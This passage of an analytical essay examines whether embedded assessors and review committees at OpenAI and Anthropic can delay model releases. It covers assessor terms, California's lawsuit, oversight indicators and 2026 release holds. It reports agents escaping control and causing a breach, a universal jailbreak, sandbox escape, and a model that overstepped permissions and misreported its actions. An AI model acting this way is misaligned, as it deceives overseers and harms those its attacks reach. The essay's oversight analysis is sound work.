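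Little federal action since then has affected who decides whether a model is released. In October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". There is no sign that this body can approve or stop a release.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

ITPro reported that OpenAI presented its new assessment program as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a developer. METR and Apollo Research have worked with OpenAI before. The other two are Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

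Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, collected the terms of the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table combines them with those that news outlets reported.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports, possibly with redactions |
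| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI with the company's own software | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
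| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and approved researchers | Findings, but none about models that only OpenAI uses |

Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI has the most detailed published terms. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavorable.

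OpenAI's protocols have sections on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo's agreement gives a better idea of how a disagreement might end. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain publicly how the missing evidence affects its findings. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

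Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitoring system for a weekend before a launch. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If the logs fell outside the agreed scope and OpenAI would not confirm the story, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. A careful reader would be suspicious but could not tell whether the problem was serious.

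These terms are still better than those of OpenAI's earlier pilot, in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the company's monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

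OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which was one of the principles for outside assessment it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding about how the company decides on launches, because publishing that would not help an attacker.

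### The promise of employee-like access

On September 12, after Anthropic's chief executive committed his company to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also embed evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Several AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that promise.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. The limits on talking to employees are probably the most damaging restriction for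 anyone investigating commercial pressure, because people are more likely to mention pressure in a conversation than to record it in a test report.

METR's work is also narrower than METR wanted. It proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior, including an analysis of internal incidents, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first phase would be "less expansive". METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on an agreement the two have not yet finished.

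Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for deciding much of what the assessors can see and offering each of them different terms. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organization has sued OpenAI, but its article illustrates why assessors need enough time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. They admitted that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

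Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Korbak has a personal dispute with OpenAI, but he worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, so he knows better than most what an outside team needs.

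OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

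The reply is a fair defense of a pilot. Full access to a company's messages and code would expose trade secrets, and some assessors also work with its competitors. A team with a narrow question may not need to read everyone's Slack messages. But Altman did not promise a pilot with narrow questions. As thezvi observes, none of the four assessments is mainly about whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find that a test for deception works well without learning that an executive ignored its result.

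Transluce may learn more about how OpenAI decides whether to release models in early 2027, when the two plan another assessment of about eight weeks. OpenAI would explain how its test results inform those decisions. If Transluce can compare that explanation with launch records, the assessment could show whether an unfavorable result has ever delayed a launch.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has come closer to keeping the same promise. On October 15, 2026, it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment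 risks. Anthropic may share architecture details after an internal review if METR has a good enough reason.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive. Because the findings can cover company practices, METR can write about how Anthropic makes decisions as well as how its models behave.

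Anthropic's other evaluators work under weaker terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at this level. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is at the highest level, with similar publication rights and employee-like access.

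An Anthropic launch could therefore depend on a biological assessment that the company can stop SecureBio from publishing. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. There are good reasons to be careful with details about pathogens, but Anthropic could protect them through redactions, as it does with METR, and still let SecureBio decide whether to publish its conclusion.

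Anthropic did not get all the terms it initially wanted in its agreement with METR. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. This suggests that evaluators can win better terms when a company needs their approval to protect its reputation, but a less demanding evaluator might have been easier to hire.

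Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners, who report to an authority that can order the bank to change. Anthropic chose METR and can presumably choose someone else in future. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, adds that large banks have teams of resident examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. A team of six can still examine a few important decisions thoroughly, especially if it chooses which ones.

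METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than many auditors. It states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. METR depends on Anthropic mainly for access, which gives it a reason not to offend the company. But unlike Boeing's delegates, METR's staff are not paid by the company they check.

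Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. However, its work for OpenAI is mostly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which is valuable but resembles product development more than outside assessment.

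### Whether an assessor can delay a release

None of these published terms gives an assessor an approval right or a veto. METR can publish a report that Anthropic dislikes, but it can't make Anthropic wait for the report before launching a model. The same is true of OpenAI's four assessors, whose first assessments focus on models in training and internal use.

Government evaluators have had the same limitation. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and, within six hours, found a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards on any topic. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and it released the model although the institute had been unable to properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the company had no obligation to listen to the institute. The article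 claimed that nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that the model was safe, though it did not claim that the model was dangerous.

An outside assessor without a veto can still delay a launch if someone else has the power to act on its report. At OpenAI, the natural recipient is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has an approval right over safety matters under the company's 2025 agreement with California. If Apollo told the committee's members directly, rather than through the chief executive's summary, that a safeguard did not work, they could refuse to approve the release until OpenAI fixed it.

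Giving assessors a veto would also make a small nonprofit responsible for decisions worth billions of dollars, and would give the company a much stronger reason to choose a lenient assessor. A better rule would require a developer to wait before releasing a model until the directors had received the assessor's findings and any objection from management. The directors would then decide. The assessor would need a deadline, as the head of risk does.

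Such a rule would require assessors to work faster than they do in the current programs. Apollo's pilot will last four months, slightly longer than the typical interval between major model releases. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on October 20 and November 5. That pace is reasonable for a serious review, but it would be too slow to help directors decide on a September launch. Assessors with permanent access could do much of the work in advance and test only what had changed in the final version.

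### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring. The case stems from the Hugging Face breach, which he attributes to a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety.

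Some of the allegations concern decisions that OpenAI's internal reviewers were supposed to influence. California claims that the company did not follow its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the breach. Better monitoring would help if staff missed the signs, but if managers saw them and chose to continue, OpenAI needs someone with the authority to stop them.

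Bonta also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks on others. The number may even be a sign of good recent monitoring at OpenAI, since a company that looks harder will find more incidents. But California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all of them and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

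In the suit, California alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

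The penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI earns in a few minutes. If it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement, the total could reach billions. The court orders may matter more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Those measures would restrict how OpenAI develops its models, even if the chief executive still decided when to release them.

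OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had published technical and independent reports since the breach, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Other labs' incidents give some weight to OpenAI's objection about being singled out, but they would not excuse the company if it misled the public about its own precautions.

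No court has ruled on any of the claims, and California's allegation that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety remains untested. If the case continues, the state's lawyers may be able to obtain internal messages and, like Elon Musk's lawyers, question executives under oath about who knew of the warnings and who decided to continue testing.

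## Testing whether the checks bind

If California's lawyers obtain OpenAI's internal messages, they may find out whether its reviewers could stop a release. A company's directors should be able to learn this without a lawsuit. A working check should sometimes change what a company releases or when, and outsiders can see some of those changes too.

### Eight indicators

Directors can see most of the evidence in the table if they ask for it. Outsiders depend more on company announcements, leaks and the technical reports, called system cards, that developers publish with new models.

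| Indicator | Warning sign | Where a director can look | Where an outsider can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | None over many launches | The reviewers' log, including withdrawn launches | Sworn testimony, company announcements |
| Conditions imposed | Only those the product team had already planned | First launch plan, compared with the final one | System cards |
| Overrides | Most refusals end in one | Signed acceptances of residual risk | Court records, leaks |
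| Days for review | Fewer than the tests need | The date reviewers received the final model | Outside testers' reports |
| Launch date | The company announces it before the review ends | Promises to customers and investors | Event schedules, advertising |
| Recorded dissent | None, even on difficult launches | Votes written before the meeting | Employees' letters, assessors' reports |
| Turnover of reviewers | Those who refuse leave sooner | Personnel files, exit interviews | Press reports, public career profiles |
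| Rule changes | A looser rule just before a launch that needs it | Drafts, and the names of those who proposed them | Published version histories |

A product team can easily make reviewers' conditions look stricter than they are. If it expects reviewers to limit a trial to 100 customers, it can propose 1,000 and then accept the cut. Directors should therefore compare the conditions with the plan the team wrote before it first spoke to the reviewers.

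Turnover among reviewers who have refused a launch needs to be compared with turnover among those who never have. If three of five in the first group leave within a year, but only one of ten in the second, the directors should find out why. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October doesn't fit this comparison, because none of them is known to have held a veto.

Rule changes are the easiest of the eight for outsiders to date, since the policies METR compared commonly describe how the company will update them. But the direction of a change matters as much as its timing. Sixteen days before it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios. OpenAI justified the release with the standard already in the 2025 text, though the timing looks suspicious. On September 28, the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI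 called for more safety documentation during training, which would make releases harder.

Dissent is the hardest indicator to see from outside. The California Attorney General alleges that the only internal records OpenAI has given him are redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". Even unredacted, messages to outsiders would be unlikely to show how a reviewer voted. Embedded assessors' reports could also omit dissent because of the limits on publishing what employees say.

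### What twenty approvals can tell

The obvious test is to count refusals. Suppose a review body has considered 20 releases and refused none. If it refuses each release independently with probability *q*, the chance of that record is (1 − *q*)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. This is the 95% upper bound on the refusal rate, because a body with a higher rate would approve all 20 releases less than 5% of the time.

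Whether this is alarming depends on how often a good reviewer would refuse. The first three refusal rates below follow from the earlier example on voting rules, in which one candidate model in ten is unsafe, and the fourth is an assumption.

| Review body | Expected refusal rate | Chance of no refusals in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers who must all agree | 34% | 0.02% |
| One independent reviewer | 16% | 3% |
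| Three independent reviewers, deciding by majority | 10% | 11% |
| Skilled reviewers at a developer that rarely submits an unsafe model | 3% | 54% |

A clean record would therefore be almost impossible for the first body and unlikely for the second, but ordinary for the fourth, whose record would usually look the same as a rubber stamp's. Lowering the upper bound to 3% would take 99 approvals in a row, or about 30 years at one major model every 110 days. Even 20 approvals would take six years. Directors can get an answer sooner by counting smaller decisions, such as requests to give a model a new tool, but several requests about the same model are not independent, so they provide less evidence than decisions on the same number of separate models.

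The calculation also leaves out models that never reach a vote. A team that expects a refusal may withdraw its model, so the reviewers have stopped a launch without refusing anything. Suppose teams foresee half of the refusals that the strictest body in the table would make, and withdraw those models. The refusal rate among the remaining models falls from 34% to 21%, and the chance of 20 straight approvals rises to 1%. If teams foresee nine refusals in ten, the rate falls to 5% and the chance rises to 36%. In that case, a company with 20 approvals and no refusals on its formal record would have started with about 29 models and withdrawn nine.

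Zico Kolter once declined to say whether his committee had ever halted a release, but later testified that its requests for information had delayed launches. A team may withdraw a model because of reviewers' concerns, but it may also do so because the model is slow or expensive. The log should therefore record when and why the team withdrew the model, and whether a reviewer had already raised a concern.

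Dissenting votes can be more informative than refusals. With the same error rates, a committee of three that decides by majority would approve 20 models in a row about 11% of the time. But one member would be expected to vote no in about 27% of its approvals, so the chance that all 20 approvals are unanimous is about 0.2%. If the minutes show 20 unanimous approvals, the members probably copied one another, settled their differences before voting, or had much easier cases than the example assumes. Votes recorded in writing before the meeting would help distinguish these explanations.

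A body can also refuse releases fairly often without being independent. If three reviewers always copied the chief executive, and he judged models as accurately as one reviewer would alone, they would refuse about three releases in 20, all of them releases he didn't want.

### Releases held back or narrowed in 2026

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra after concluding on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The conclusion followed several days of evaluations and expert assessments. As OpenAI moved the paused Astra work to stricter security standards, it gave priority to safety and alignment research.

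By September 1, OpenAI had stronger evidence of the danger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

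OpenAI delayed the release while it strengthened the safeguards, then limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model, though other safeguards might have caught them. OpenAI's testers were running a new round of attacks when the company announced that the safeguards were sufficient. Testing after a launch can be useful, but it is a check on the launch only if a bad result could still have stopped it.

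OpenAI did not say which person or body made these decisions. The government apparently didn't order the delay, since a White House official said the company had told the administration about it voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The same article quotes an OpenAI engineer who told a security conference earlier that week that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Management had presumably accepted some delay before it knew the Astra results.

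The commercial cost is hard to establish because OpenAI had not announced a release date. The rollout began 27 days after the August 7 announcement. OpenAI earns about $3 billion in four weeks, but it kept selling its older models. Assuming Astra would have raised sales by a tenth, a four-week delay would have cost about $300 million.

There was also evidence that could have supported a firmer objection. In OpenAI's tests with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. The institute's attacks were simulated, and the tests differed, so the results may both be right. A reviewer who had both results before the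 launch could reasonably have refused to approve it, and OpenAI would then have had to decide whether to launch anyway.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a planned launch. OpenAI intended to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Internal testers found that it sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, which did not identify the evaluations.

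The model was also less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that there was a trade-off between this persistence and staying within the authorized scope. An executive who wanted to launch could have presented the persistence as an improvement and the lapses as a drawback that came with it.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. This is good evidence that staff who assess risk can influence a launch, though it doesn't establish who made the final decision. OpenAI also delayed the model at a commercially awkward time. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* (Asianet Newsable), and OpenAI's developer conference began the next day.

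The delay was fairly short. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers therefore got a new version about two and a half to seven weeks later than they would have with an October launch. It is less clear how much revenue the delay cost, because GPT-6.2 sold poorly at first and the model OpenAI held back might have sold no better.

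Sam Altman also had reasons to favor holding GPT-6.1 Astra back. The Siasat Daily reports that he had already joined other executives in calling for a slowdown, and that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. AI executives were due at the White House the next day, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was scheduled for later that week. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. An accident after launch would have been unusually damaging, whatever Altman thought of the model.

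Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding software bugs, then released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Because she is a product executive, her comment suggests that the business side accepted the restriction, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer had insisted on it first. Anthropic also called for a global pause in AI development in June. That is consistent with the chief executive being cautious, but the call came after the original decision and was the company's statement rather than his own.

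How much a company loses in sales by limiting access to a model depends on who would have bought it. A specialized security product such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has a narrow market anyway. Limiting the release of a general model like Mythos gives up more sales, though the company can still earn money and goodwill from the customers it admits.

Meta's delay of its Muse model can't be a test of a veto, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors. Nobody inside the company could have held the model back for long without his agreement.

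### The case that would be a test

A hold that the chief executive wanted is almost no evidence that a committee's veto works, because the hold would probably have happened without one. Suppose a director thinks the veto is equally likely to work or not. If the chief executive already favors a hold, the company might hold the model 95% of the time either way, so seeing a hold should leave the director's belief that the veto works at 50%. If the chief executive wants to launch, a hold might happen 90% of the time with a working veto and 10% of the time without one, so seeing a hold should raise that belief to 90%.

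Outsiders usually don't know what the chief executive wanted. If they think there was an 80% chance that Altman already favored holding GPT-6.1 Astra, then with the same invented figures, their belief in the veto rises only from 50% to about 55%. His public support for a slowdown doesn't prove what he wanted either, because an executive can call for an industry-wide slowdown and still want his own next model out on time.

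A proper test would need written evidence, from before the decision, that the chief executive wanted to launch. Someone with a stated power to stop the launch would then have to refuse, even though refusing would hurt the company significantly. The model would stay unreleased until the objection was answered, or a higher authority would override the refusal under its own name. The person who refused would also need to have the same job, staff and powers a year later. Otherwise, a company could obey one refusal and then prevent another by removing that person or weakening the role.

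None of the holds described above clearly meets these conditions. The two delays that Kolter's committee formally requested come closer, but management did not resist them, so Altman may have been happy to accept them. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is closer to a test of the opposite case, where a launch goes ahead despite objections, because OpenAI released it despite its testers' doubts. Those testers had no veto, however, so the case shows only that OpenAI gave their advice little weight on that occasion.

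An incident on September 20, 2026 tested OpenAI's rule that staff must dismiss a serious security alarm or pause the training run within 30 minutes. An agent in training reached a public chatbot it was not supposed to be able to use. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Unless staff contained the agent sooner in some other way, they exceeded the limit by about two hours, even though they did not have to persuade an executive.

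Better tests of whether the checks bind may be coming. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and employees who know these models told Mills they fear executives will choose profit over safety.

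These sources are anonymous and describe fears rather than actual refusals. The companies also stressed caution in their replies: OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements, and Anthropic said it may hold models back even if that hurts the company. Altman praised his chief scientist's November proposal to limit AI development across the industry as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. As long as he takes that view, another hold at OpenAI would be weak evidence that anyone could impose one on him, because he might have agreed to it anyway.

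A company may also give up less than it appears to when it withholds a model from the public. One option under discussion is to reserve the most capable models for internal use, where they are already valuable. According to Exame, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, and mathematical software communities say they have formally verified it. A chief executive might therefore readily accept a reviewer's veto of a public launch while employees kept using the model to build its successor.

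Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If that is right, a dispute before launch may reveal more about whether the checks bind than a dispute over the launch itself. This could happen if a reviewer refused to let the company's own researchers use a model that the chief executive wanted for the next round of development. Outsiders might never hear about the refusal unless an assessor, a director or a court made it public.
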